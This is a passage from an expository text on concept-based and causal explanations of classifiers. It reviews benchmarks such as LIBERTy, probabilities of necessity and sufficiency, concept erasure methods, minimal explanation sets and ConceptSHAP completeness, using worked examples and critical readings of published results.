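| Disease | A post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Seven symptoms | 932 |
| CV screening | A job applicant's personal statement | Three grades of applicant | Race, gender, age, education and four others | 998 |

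In the CV data, for example, the equation for education is

education = round(0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise)

with the result kept between 0 (high school) and 3 (doctorate). Women are coded 0 and men 1, the three age groups 0 to 2, and race from 0 (Black) to 3 (Asian). For a Hispanic woman (race 1) in the middle age group (1) with noise of 0.5, the sum is 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.3, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. To make her a man, we keep the noise at 0.5 and recompute. The sum is now 1.7, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. The new value then goes into the equations for work experience and the other concepts that depend on education. The reference is therefore a total effect.

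GPT-4o then writes both texts from the concept values, a persona with details such as the applicant's motivation, and a template based on the structure of a real text. The persona and template are the same for both texts in a pair. The researchers also set GPT-4o to always pick the most likely next word, so that its word choice adds no unrecorded randomness.

Even when the noise is held fixed, the rest of the wording can change. In one published pair, a male nurse becomes female, and under the equations her department changes from psychiatry to intensive care. But GPT-4o also dropped the name James and changed the licence for which the nurse first trained. These differences count as part of the concept's effect because the changed concept values led GPT-4o to make them. An explanation method can't be expected to predict them for a single text, but they should partly cancel out when effects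 are averaged over many texts.

Thirteen people checked a sample of the texts. They found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts overall and 85% in the CVs. They rated the pairs 4.4 out of 5 for how plausibly the second text could have come from the same person if the concept had been different.

### Which methods recovered the effects

*LIBERTy* tests explanations of five models. DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 were trained on the generated texts. Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o got only instructions. The table shows the average scores for individual texts:

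| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained to predict the outcome | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasure | 0.65 | 0.46 |

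The erasure scores come from a method called LEACE and cover only the disease posts and the three trained models. On that subset, generated counterfactuals averaged 0.59 and 0.47, so they had a smaller error than erasure, but the two methods ranked effects about equally well.

The winning method, fine-tuned matching, uses a DeBERTa encoder trained on the prediction task, which gives it an advantage in explaining the DeBERTa classifier. Its error on that classifier was 0.16, compared with 0.34 for the next best method. On GPT-4o, its error was 0.48, and the next best method's was 0.52. For CVs judged by GPT-4o, generated counterfactuals had the lowest error, at 0.43.

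It is also unclear why fine-tuned matching works so well. An encoder trained to predict an outcome should place texts with the same outcome close together. For a three-star review that complains about a rude waiter, the nearest review with good service will probably also have three stars, perhaps because the food was worse, so the estimated effect of service would be close to zero. This may have happened in the restaurant reviews, where matching with an encoder trained on the stars was no better than choosing at random. *LIBERTy* suggests that its encoder learns features relevant to the task and so finds more meaningful neighbours, but this doesn't explain why the estimates don't shrink towards zero. The paper also says that its matching results resemble those of Gat and colleagues, but its results for fine-tuned matching don't.

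For global explanations, *LIBERTy* ranks concepts by a single importance score, based on each concept's average effects, and checks how well each method reproduces the ranking. Fine-tuned matching ordered 86% of concept pairs correctly on the violence data, 88% on the disease data and 78% on the CVs. It ranked all seven concepts in the violence data correctly for both DeBERTa and T5. ConceptShap, which divides credit for a model's performance among TCAV's concept vectors, ordered 44%, 33% and 45% of the pairs correctly, worse than guessing.

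The researchers also published the three most important concepts according to each method, for one model per dataset:

| | Violence, Qwen-2.5 | Disease, DeBERTa | CVs, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True ranking** | Gender, department, age | Light sensitivity, facial pain, dizziness | Work experience, education, race |
| **Fine-tuned matching** | Gender, seniority, age | Light sensitivity, dizziness, facial pain | Education, work experience, age |
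| **Generated counterfactuals** | Gender, age, race | Weakness, dizziness, light sensitivity | Education, work experience, socioeconomic status |
| **Erasure** | Not tested | Dizziness, light sensitivity, headache | Not tested |
| **ConceptShap** | Gender, race, seniority | Dizziness, nasal congestion, weakness | Not tested |

Every method misses at least one true concept somewhere, although fine-tuned matching finds all three for the disease posts. The most worrying omission is race in the last column, which neither method lists even though it is among the three concepts with the largest effects on GPT-4o's judgement of CVs. An auditor relying on either list would miss the concept that probably concerned her most.

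### Why the ranking of methods reversed

Generated counterfactuals easily beat matching on the restaurant reviews but lost to it on *LIBERTy*. The *LIBERTy* paper attributes the reversal to how the reference texts were produced. For the restaurant reviews, crowdworkers made small edits to existing texts, much as language models do. On this view, the earlier benchmark measured how well a model imitates human editing. In the new datasets, the references follow from equations that the editing model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, had no access to, while matching draws on texts that come from those same equations.

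The earlier results partly support this explanation. Gat and colleagues' best method, a small model trained on the crowdworkers' edits, beat the much larger ChatGPT, as we would expect if the benchmark rewards imitation of the editors.

But the disease posts are hard to reconcile with it. In their equations, dizziness, fever, weakness and facial pain don't affect any other symptom, so an edit that changes only the requested one should be correct. Only light sensitivity and nasal congestion affect another symptom, headache. Yet generated counterfactuals did worst on this dataset, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. On the violence data, where the concepts affect one another much more, the error was 0.47 and the order-faithfulness 0.58.

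Matching on predicted concept values has a similar problem. It looks for a text in which all the other concepts are the same, so it estimates something close to the direct effect, while the reference is the total effect. It still did better than generated texts, even though the prompt for those texts listed the other concepts that might need to change when the target concept changes. Knowledge of the causal mechanism therefore can't fully explain why matching did well.

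Wording is another possible reason. GPT-4o wrote all the texts available for matching, using the same kinds of template and persona as for the references. Gemini's edits may describe a symptom in words that a classifier trained on GPT-4o's texts has rarely seen. This would give matching an advantage that it might not have with texts by many different people. But wording can't be the only reason, because generated texts also did badly on the disease posts for Llama and GPT-4o, which had no such training.

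The scoring may also have contributed. For Llama on the disease posts, generated counterfactuals had an order-faithfulness of 0.10, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Perhaps many edits left Llama's output unchanged, producing ties that counted as errors. Matching averages the three closest texts, which makes ties less likely, while the generated estimates appear to use one text each. Averaging alone probably doesn't explain the gap in error distance, since Gat and colleagues found that using even ten generated texts reduced the error only slightly.

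The choice of prompt made little difference. In a comparison of four prompts on the CVs, the one used for the main results had an error of 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.54. The paper's text describes this prompt as the best of the four, but its table shows that another did better on both measures, with an error of 0.54 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58.

A better way to generate the texts might help more. *RATE* (2024) explains reward models, which score language models' answers. To deal with rewrites that also change grammar or tone, it rewrites each text twice, first changing the concept and then changing it back. Comparing the two rewrites should cancel out the side effects they share, much as decoding an image with both concept labels would. Both this method and human edits could be tested on *LIBERTy*. If the human edits also scored badly there, that would be good evidence that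 the two benchmarks measure different things.

The reversal shows that a method that succeeds on one benchmark may not succeed on another. It doesn't establish that matching is better for real documents, because the texts are synthetic and a hospital or employer may not have a large set of comparable documents with labelled concepts. All five explained models, and the Gemini model that wrote the edits, also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be better editors.

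### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

Since the true effects are known, *LIBERTy* can also measure how strongly each model responds to a concept. Its sensitivity score adds up the absolute changes in all the class scores, so it can range from 0 to 2, and then averages over texts. The "true effect" in the table is how much the intervention changes the outcome according to the equations:

| Dataset and concept | True effect | Qwen-2.5 (trained) | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o |
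|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: race | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Violence: gender | 1.27 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Violence: age | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Violence: department | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 1.20 |
| CVs: race | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CVs: gender | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| CVs: age | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| CVs: certificates | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The two models that received only instructions usually respond less to race, gender and age than the trained models. The researchers believe this reflects efforts to reduce bias after the models' initial training.

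The figures only weakly support that conclusion. Llama's scores on the violence data are almost the same for every concept, including non-demographic ones, so it seems to respond weakly to everything. Its scores may even come mostly from incidental differences in wording between the two texts. GPT-4o responds weakly to certificates as well, and its response to race in the violence data is larger than the true effect.

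Another, simpler explanation is that the trained models saw examples in which these concepts affected the outcome, because the researchers wrote the equations that way. Llama and GPT-4o could not have learned those made-up relationships. The scores also include indirect effects, so GPT-4o's response to race in the CVs may come entirely from the change in education that follows from changing race. Only the direct effect would show whether GPT-4o disregards race itself.

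### Explanations that language models write

Some later work applies similar tests to the explanations language models give of their own answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses another language model to rewrite questions with one concept changed, and estimates how much each concept affects the answers. It then checks whether the effects correlate with how often the model's explanations cite the concept as a reason. The estimates depend on how well a language model edits the questions, so the reversal on *LIBERTy* is a reason for caution.

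*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same idea as a training goal. It inserts a factor into the input and rewards the model for mentioning it if and only if the factor changes the decision. This also penalises explanations that list irrelevant factors, which a test for missing causes alone would overlook.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a looser test by checking whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. They did for every model tested, raising prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. However, an explanation can improve predictions by naming something that only accompanies the cause, as cars accompany bicycles in the street photos.

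## Necessary concepts, sufficient concepts and combinations

The average effect of a concept doesn't show whether a prediction needs that concept, or whether the concept is enough by itself. Suppose a classifier outputs "zebra" if it finds stripes or hooves, and every zebra photo shows both. Removing only the stripes or only the hooves doesn't change the prediction, because the other concept is still there, so neither is necessary. Removing both does change it. Adding either concept to a photo of an empty field is enough to get "zebra", so each is sufficient.

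A second classifier outputs "zebra" only if it finds both stripes and hooves. We test the two classifiers on the same photos, half of zebras and half of empty fields, and count a prediction of "zebra" as 1 and any other prediction as 0:

| | Stripes or hooves | Stripes and hooves |
|---|---|---|
| **Remove stripes from zebra photos** | Still "zebra" | No longer "zebra" |
| **Add stripes to empty fields** | Becomes "zebra" | Still not "zebra" |
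| **Average effect of stripes** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A developer who knows only that the average effect is 0.5 can't tell whether her classifier would label a striped sofa a zebra.

### The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Two probabilities separate these cases. The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns images that lack the concept C and get some other prediction. It is the share of them whose prediction would become "zebra" if we added the concept:

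PS = P("zebra" under do(C = 1) | C = 0, prediction not "zebra")

The probability of necessity (PN) concerns images that have the concept and get the prediction "zebra". It is the share of them that would lose this prediction if we removed the concept:

PN = P(not "zebra" under do(C = 0) | C = 1, prediction "zebra")

For stripes, the first classifier has a PS of 1 and a PN of 0, and the second has a PS of 0 and a PN of 1. If adding the concept never turns "zebra" into another prediction, the average effect is a weighted sum of the two:

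average effect = PN × P(C = 1, "zebra") + PS × P(C = 0, not "zebra")

Both weights are 0.5 in this dataset, so the sum is 0.5 for either classifier.

These probabilities count only changes in the prediction. A concept may count as unnecessary even if removing it lowers a score from 0.99 to 0.60, but it counts as necessary if removing it lowers a score from 0.51 to 0.49. The probabilities are therefore better suited to questions about decisions, such as whether an applicant would have got the loan, than to questions about how strongly a classifier responds.

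### Sufficient changes to a face

Bjøru and colleagues base their explanations on the probability of sufficiency, which they calculate with a causal graph of the concepts and an image generator. For a single photo, the explanation gives the probability that the prediction would have changed if a concept had been different. In one example, a classifier labelled a man and a woman as young. Adding glasses didn't change either prediction. Adding grey hair was enough to make the classifier label the man old, but not the woman.

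A global explanation averages the effect of changing a concept over a group. Among people without grey hair whom the classifier labelled young, adding grey hair changed the prediction to "old" for 31.8%. Adding glasses did so for 0.2% and removing makeup for none. Grey hair was sufficient for 58.0% of the men but 18.1% of the women. Among people who already wore glasses, it was sufficient for 81.4% of the men and 40.0% of the women, but these figures come from just 43 men and 15 women.

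When a concept can only be present or absent, the same number measures both sufficiency and necessity. If adding grey hair is enough to change "young" to "old", then the absence of grey hair was necessary for "young", as it was for 31.8% of the group. Bjøru and colleagues point out that sufficiency and necessity can differ when a concept has more than two values. For example, changing brown hair to grey might change the prediction while changing it to blonde doesn't, so brown hair in particular wasn't necessary for the prediction.

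They also explained a classifier of attractiveness and compared the results with TCAV. The table covers people whom the classifier labelled unattractive. The sufficiency columns, which cover only young people, give the probability that the change makes the label "attractive":

| Change | Sufficiency, women | Sufficiency, men | TCAV, women | TCAV, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a big nose | 0.574 | 0.147 | 0.745 | 0.714 |
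| Add a pointy nose | 0.350 | 0.306 | 0.660 | 0.646 |
| Add a smile | 0.242 | 0.181 | 0.642 | 0.588 |
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.085 | 0.214 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

The results in the fourth row are compatible, because a small step towards arched eyebrows could raise nearly every man's score without taking many over the threshold. The last row is harder to reconcile. Removing arched eyebrows was sufficient for 21.4% of the men, but according to TCAV, a step in that direction almost always lowers the score. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the TCAV direction includes concepts that tend to accompany arched eyebrows. Another possible explanation is that the generator changes more than the eyebrows.

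They describe one such side effect themselves. Their generator represents age only as "young" or "old", so when it edits the hair of someone who is nearly old, it may also make the person look slightly younger. That can be enough to change the classifier's prediction, and the explanation would wrongly attribute the change to the hair. For the age classifier, the near-zero results for glasses and makeup suggest that such side effects rarely turn "young" into "old" by themselves. But these results don't rule out a problem specific to the grey-haired images, which were of poorer quality.

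### When a classifier treats a concept as sufficient

A classifier may treat a concept as sufficient when it shouldn't. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships Learned by Abusive Language*, studied classifiers that detect abusive posts. Words such as "disgusting" are common in abuse, so a classifier may learn to label any post that contains them as abusive, including posts by people describing the discrimination they face. Nejadgholi and colleagues call this false global sufficiency, meaning that the classifier labels every text with the concept as abusive, whatever the context, even though the concept doesn't make a text abusive.

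They compared three public classifiers, named after their training data: Jigsaw, Civil Comments and TweetEval. The concept was describing a protected group, such as women or immigrants, with negative emotion words. They tested the classifiers on 280 sentences from HateCheck, a public set of test cases for hate-speech detectors. Half were hateful ("[group] are disgusting") and half objected to hate ("You have to stop calling [group] disgusting"). All 280 contain the concept, so a classifier that treats it as sufficient can't tell the two halves apart.

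They measured accuracy at every possible threshold between 0 and 1, since a strict moderator and a lenient one would choose different thresholds. The false sufficiency score is 1 minus the average accuracy. It has a simpler form. A hateful sentence with a score of 0.8 is classified correctly at 80% of thresholds, and a harmless one with the same score at 20%. Averaging over equal numbers of both gives

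false sufficiency = 0.5 − (average score of hateful sentences − average score of harmless ones) / 2

The score was 0.40 for Jigsaw, 0.41 for Civil Comments and 0.50 for TweetEval, so the average scores of hateful and harmless sentences differed by about 0.20, 0.18 and 0.00 respectively. On average, TweetEval gave sentences that object to hate about the same score as hateful ones.

A classifier that labelled no sentences abusive would also get 0.50, so the measure can't establish sufficiency by itself. But all three classifiers labelled most sentences in both halves abusive over a wide range of thresholds, which fits Nejadgholi and colleagues' interpretation.

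Writing such test sentences takes work, so they also looked for a substitute based on TCAV. They learned the concept's direction from short sentences that combine a group with a negative word, then measured the classifier's sensitivity to that direction on 2,000 tweets. Besides the usual TCAV score, they computed a magnitude, which is the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the number of tweets.

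| Classifier | False sufficiency | TCAV score (random concepts) | Magnitude (random concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.04 (0.05) |
| Civil Comments | 0.41 | 0.67 (0.5) | 0.05 (0.00) |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.15 (0.01) |

The usual score can't distinguish Jigsaw from TweetEval, but the magnitude correctly singles out TweetEval.

A second experiment used groups without special protection, such as doctors and football players, and four separate emotions. The two measures agree less here than Nejadgholi and colleagues suggest. TweetEval again scored highest on both. But Civil Comments scored higher than Jigsaw for every emotion on the test sentences, and lower on the magnitude. The two measures also rank the emotions differently. For Jigsaw, disgust had the lowest false sufficiency (0.08, compared with 0.28 for anger) but the highest magnitude (0.08, compared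 with 0.05).

This isn't surprising, because a classifier can respond strongly to a concept while its prediction still depends on the concept's context. The size of a sensitivity may also depend on the scale of a network's unbounded scores, so comparing sizes across networks is risky. The size may help identify an extreme case, but three classifiers are too few to show that it measures sufficiency.

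### Erasing a concept from the activations

Some tests check whether a concept is necessary by erasing it from the network's activations instead of editing the input. An earlier technique, probing, trains a small classifier to predict a property from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Amnesic probing, as Nejadgholi and colleagues describe it, tests for such use by removing the property and checking whether the predictions change.

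Canizales and Gopinath compare three ways to erase a concept. They map a network's activations into the space of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. Each concept's name has a vector in that space. They erase concepts there and map the result back.

Orthogonal erasure, their own method, looks for the smallest change that brings the erased concepts to zero and leaves the other listed concepts as they were. Let z be the photo's activations, and let C be a matrix with one concept vector per column. The current concept values are Cᵀz. The desired values t are the same, except for a zero at each erased concept. The new activations are

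r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t), where G = CᵀC

and G⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which works like an inverse even when some concept vectors are redundant. If the concept vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, this just subtracts the photo's component along each erased concept.

When concept vectors overlap, the result of erasing one concept depends on which others are on the list. Suppose "harbour" is (1, 0), "sea" is (0.6, 0.8), and a photo has activations (1, 1). If "harbour" is the only concept on the list, erasing it gives (0, 1). If "sea" is also on the list, the photo's "sea" value of 1.4 has to stay the same, so erasing "harbour" gives (0, 1.75), which increases the second activation by 75%.

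LEACE, which did poorly on the *LIBERTy* text benchmark, needs photos labelled for the concept. It changes the activations as little as possible while removing all correlation between them and the label, so that no linear classifier can detect the concept from them.

This can bring confounding back. Take the 200 street photos from the earlier example, of which 90 show a bicycle and a car, 10 only a bicycle, 10 only a car and 90 neither. The network has one activation for bicycles and one for cars, and its "bicycle" score ignores cars. To erase "car", LEACE replaces the car activation with a constant. It must also remove the correlation between cars and the bicycle activation, so it subtracts 0.8 from the bicycle activation in photos with a car, then adds 0.4 in every photo to restore the average. In a photo with both objects, the bicycle activation falls from 1 to 0.6. This lowers the "bicycle"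 score, so the car appears to affect it.

The third method, SPLiCE, rebuilds the activations as a sum of a few concept vectors, leaving out the erased concepts. The rebuilt activations are only approximate. For one of the networks, VGG19, they often changed the prediction even when no concept was erased, so Canizales and Gopinath didn't use SPLiCE with that network.

### Erasing a concept and removing the thing

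Canizales and Gopinath tested whether erasing concepts from the activations has the same effect as removing the corresponding things from the photo. They took photos in which erasing a set of concepts changed the prediction, such as "sea" and "freight" for ships, or "driver" and "parking" for cars. They used a diffusion model to remove the corresponding things from these photos, usually replacing them with white. In 96% of the edited photos, the prediction stayed the same.

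When they passed the edited photos through the network, the removed concepts were still positively present in the activations. They conclude that the network may infer the sea from the ship. Alternatively, the vector for "sea" may partly represent ships, because captions often mention the two together, so erasing "sea" would remove some of the evidence for the ship itself. Under either explanation, it would be wrong to report that this classifier needs the sea in a photo to recognise a ship, even though erasing "sea" and "freight" changed the prediction.

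The erasure can also be incomplete. In one check, a separate linear model measured how strongly "wheels" was present in photos with wheels. Erasing "wheels" in CLIP's space and mapping back lowered this measure only from 0.92 to 0.79. Erasing "ears" lowered it nearly as much, to 0.84. Erasure worked better in other checks. For ResNet18, erasing "wings" lowered the measure for wings from 0.18 to −0.27, while erasing "horns" lowered it only to 0.14.

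### Minimal sets of concepts

In the zebra example, no single concept is necessary, but stripes and hooves are necessary as a pair. Canizales and Gopinath therefore look for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set: as long as we keep these concepts, the prediction stays the same whichever others we erase, and no smaller part of the set will do. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction while all the other concepts stay. Here are both for a photo with stripes, hooves and a mane:

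| The classifier outputs "zebra" if it finds | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal sets whose erasure changes the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes or hooves | {stripes}, {hooves} | {stripes, hooves} |
| Stripes and hooves | {stripes, hooves} | {stripes}, {hooves} |
| A mane, or both stripes and hooves | {mane}, {stripes, hooves} | {mane, stripes}, {mane, hooves} |

Sufficient sets and contrastive sets determine each other. Every sufficient set must share at least one concept with every contrastive set. Otherwise, we could keep the whole sufficient set and still change the prediction by erasing the contrastive one, which is impossible because a sufficient set guarantees the prediction. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive set, and vice versa. Computer scientists call these minimal hitting sets. A concept that is necessary by itself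 therefore belongs to every sufficient set.

### An assumption that makes checking cheap

To confirm that a set of concepts is sufficient, we have to try every combination of the other concepts. With 300 concepts and a set of 10, there are 2²⁹⁰ combinations. Canizales and Gopinath avoid this by assuming monotonicity, which means that restoring an erased concept never turns the original prediction into a different one. Under this assumption, we only need to check the prediction once, with every concept outside the set erased. If the prediction stays the same, it will also stay the same when we restore any of them.

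The assumption often fails. Canizales and Gopinath took up to 50 of the most widely applicable sufficient sets for a group of photos and restored ten random concepts, one at a time. The original prediction stayed the same in 71% to 99% of cases for photos that a network had classified correctly, depending on the network and class, and in 53% to 99% for misclassified photos. They consider these rates high enough to support the method in a probabilistic sense. That seems fair at 99%, but at 53% a supposedly sufficient set fails to secure the prediction almost half the time.

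Contrastive sets depend less on monotonicity. If erasing only part of a minimal set changed the prediction, that part would be a smaller contrastive set, so it is enough to check the effect of erasing the whole set. Canizales and Gopinath prove that their simplified definition therefore stays correct without monotonicity. Their main search procedure does rely on monotonicity, because it shrinks a set by trying to drop one concept at a time. Without monotonicity, dropping two concepts together might leave a contrastive set even when dropping either one alone doesn't, so the search could stop too early and return sets that aren't minimal.

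The same problem arises with pixels. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show a small set of pixels that is enough for a network to output "ladybug" when all the others are masked. Revealing a few more pixels of the same photo changes the prediction to a newt. They avoid assuming monotonicity by claiming only that the pixels suffice when the rest are masked.

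They also distinguish sufficient sets of pixels from what they call complete ones, which are both sufficient and necessary. The classifier labelled one photo "washbasin" with a score of 0.6. A tiny set of its pixels was sufficient for the same label, but with a score of only 0.04. A complete set scored 0.757, higher than the whole photo, and hiding it changed the prediction to "toilet seat". Reproducing the original score required a set that covered 82% of the image. Their method finds all these sets in about 6 seconds per photo and needs no access to the inside of the network. But each set applies to only one photo, whereas we can count how often the same set of concepts recurs.

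### Searching for the sets

Canizales and Gopinath use three search procedures. The simplest tries every set of one or two concepts. The second uses the connection between the two kinds of set:

1. Find a smallest set of concepts that overlaps with every contrastive set found so far.
2. Erase everything else and run the classifier.
3. If the prediction stays the same, shrink the set to a minimal sufficient one.
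4. If the prediction changes, the erased concepts contain a contrastive set, so shrink them to a minimal one.
5. Add the result to the list and repeat, up to 250 times.

The third procedure collects every set that the second one found for any photo in a group and tests each one on all the other photos in the group, so it favours sets that apply widely.

They tried these procedures on three networks: CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19. The photos came from RIVAL10, with ten classes of animals and vehicles, and from EuroSAT, with ten classes of satellite images, such as lakes and farmland. Each network had a vocabulary of 150 to 300 concepts. The researchers explained one behaviour at a time, such as "cars correctly classified as cars" or "deer classified as cars". The table gives approximate running times for 700 photos:

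| Search | Orthogonal erasure or SPLiCE | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping sets | 5 to 10 minutes | Often more than the 10-hour limit |
| Every set of one or two concepts | 1.5 to 2 hours | 2 hours for 150 concepts, 10 hours for 500 |
| Testing sets across photos | 5 hours (orthogonal), 2 hours (SPLiCE) | Slowest; could exceed 40 GB of memory |

LEACE is slow because it calculates a new adjustment for every combination of concepts. It found hardly any sufficient sets, because finding one usually requires erasing almost the whole vocabulary.

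### Counting sets over many photos

To turn sets for single photos into a global explanation, Canizales and Gopinath count how many photos each set applies to. They keep track of signs, since a concept's strength in a photo can be negative. A set's coverage is the share of photos for which it is a valid explanation. The table shows some of the sufficient sets with the highest coverage, using orthogonal erasure:

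| Correctly classified photos | Network | Sufficient sets and their coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | ResNet18 | Negative "flight" 88%, "taxi" 86% |
| Deer | CLIP | "Hunting" 74%, "wildlife" 64% |
| Frogs | CLIP | "Reptile" 94% |
| Cats | VGG19 | "Milk" 57% |
| Farmland from above | ResNet18 | "Plate" 99% |
| Farmland from above | VGG19 | "Modest" 96%, "memorial" 90%, "jacket" 88% |

"Taxi" and "wildlife" make sense. But satellite images of fields contain no jackets, so the direction named "jacket" must represent something else in VGG19. Canizales and Gopinath suggest that the mapping between VGG19 and CLIP may cause the less plausible sets. High coverage therefore shows that a direction affects the network's predictions for many photos, but the direction's name may still be wrong.

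A similar problem affects some combinations. For deer, one of ResNet18's sets combined positive "racks" with negative "industrial". The researchers interpret this as the network separating antlers from storage racks. But the ambiguity is in the word, and ResNet18 learned only from pictures and class labels, so the combination may reflect how CLIP represents "racks" rather than how ResNet18 recognises deer.

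They tested whether the sets generalise by splitting the photos for each behaviour into two halves and comparing the five most frequent sets in each. In most cases, the lists overlapped far more than expected by chance, which is good evidence that the results don't depend on a few unusual photos. The concepts could still be wrong, because a mislabelled direction such as "jacket" could recur just as reliably in both halves.

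The results depended on the method of erasure. For correctly classified cars, erasing "civic", presumably as in the Honda Civic, changed the prediction in 88% of photos with LEACE and 47% with SPLiCE. With orthogonal erasure, no set of concepts had a coverage above 19%, and the most common set combined six concepts. The network and the photos were the same each time, so a claim that a concept is necessary to a network is incomplete without the method of erasure. The higher figure for LEACE could be due to the same kind of confounding as in the bicycle example, since LEACE also removes whatever else correlates with the concept.

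### Hundreds of valid explanations

One photo can have many minimal sets. For correctly classified cars, the second search found an average of 43 sufficient and 8 contrastive sets per photo. Testing sets across photos raised these averages to 548 and 1,602. Lakes that VGG19 classified as pasture had more than 10,000 sufficient sets per photo. All of these sets count as valid, so someone who wants to defend a classifier could choose one that includes wheels and leave out one that includes the road.

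Canizales and Gopinath respond by choosing a few sets that together cover as many photos as possible. For the four behaviours they discuss most, at least one method of erasure covered every photo with five sets or fewer, and others needed up to ten. Sets with one or two concepts tended to cover more photos than larger sets. Canizales and Gopinath take these results as evidence that a short list captures a behaviour. However, if every photo has hundreds of valid sets, it is easy to cover all the photos, and many other short lists might have covered them equally well.

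Such a list can leave out the rule the classifier follows. Suppose a classifier outputs "car" if it finds at least three of ten concepts, such as wheels, headlights and a number plate, and every car photo shows all ten. Each photo then has 120 minimal sufficient sets, one for each way to choose three concepts from ten, and 45 contrastive sets of eight concepts each. Any one of the sufficient sets covers every photo, so a procedure that aims for coverage would pick one and stop. The explanation might read "wheels, headlights and number plate", but if a developer hid those three things, the classifier would still output "car". The rule "any three of these ten" describes the classifier completely, but the procedure can't produce it because it only chooses among separate sets.

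## What is lost when many effects become a short summary

Suppose a classifier sorts holiday photos by season, and an analyst wants to explain its "summer" score in a few lines. She has 10,000 photos and could test 200 concepts, and each test gives a change in score for each of the four seasons. That makes 8 million individual effects. Five steps reduce them to a list of four names:

| Step | What remains | What the step discards |
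|---|---|---|
| Choose 20 of the 200 concepts | 800,000 effects | Any cause outside the list |
| Average over the photos | 80 effects | Differences between photos |
| Combine the four seasons | 20 numbers | Which season gains and which loses |
| Rank the concepts | 20 positions | The distances between the numbers |
| Keep the top four | 4 names | Everything below the cut |

### Choosing the vocabulary

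The list of concepts may leave out something the classifier uses. To detect this, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how well a set of concepts can replace the network's activations. They record how strongly each part of an input matches each concept's direction in the activations. A small extra network then tries to rebuild the activations from these matches alone, and the rest of the classifier makes a prediction from the result. The completeness score is

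completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the classifier − accuracy of guessing)

Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97 for a classifier of film reviews. The classifier was right 90% of the time and guessing would be right 50% of the time, so predictions from the four concepts must have been right about 89% of the time.

Leaving out a single concept can reduce the completeness score from 1 to 0. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 if an odd number of concepts is present, where each concept has an independent 50% chance of being present. If we don't know whether one of the concepts is present, we can only guess the output, even if we know about all the others.

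They divide the completeness score among the concepts with a method called ConceptSHAP. It adapts Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. With m concepts, the share of concept i is

share of i = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [completeness(S and i) − completeness(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other concepts. This is the same as adding the concepts one at a time in every possible order, noting how much completeness rises when concept i joins, and averaging these rises. The shares add up to the completeness of the whole list.

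A concept's share of completeness isn't its causal effect, as the earlier example of 200 street photos shows. The classifier recognises every bicycle and ignores cars. If we guess "bicycle" whenever we see a car, we are right for 180 of the 200 photos, so "car" alone has a completeness of 0.8. "Bicycle" alone has a completeness of 1, and so do the two together. "Car" therefore adds 0.8 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its ConceptSHAP share is the average, 0.4. If the analyst forgets to list "bicycle", the share of "car" rises to 0.8. Her list then looks fairly complete but contains no cause of the prediction.

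A low completeness score shows that the list of concepts is missing something, but a high score may only mean that the list contains good stand-ins for the real causes. In a collection of animal photos, Yeh and colleagues found that a grass texture was important for "squirrel", "rabbit" and "bobcat", which they note all appear in prairie. This finding doesn't show whether the network would recognise a rabbit on a carpet.

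The film reviews allow a comparison with an actual intervention. The researchers took five phrases typical of one concept, added them to the end of every test review, and recorded the average score for "positive", which had been 0.516. The last column gives the change:

| Concept | Some frequent words | ConceptSHAP share | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | −0.413 |
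| 2 | not, too, never | 0.306 | −0.152 |
| 3 | like, love, good | 0.174 | +0.078 |
| 4 | excellent, perfect, wonderful | 0.141 | +0.162 |

The shares are all positive, so they don't show that the first two concepts count against a film. The order is also different. Concept 2 has the largest share, but its phrases changed the score only about a third as much as those of concept 1. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps to detect mildly negative reviews, which would make it useful for recovering predictions even if its effect is modest. (The shares add up to 0.90 instead of 0.97, presumably because they are estimates.)

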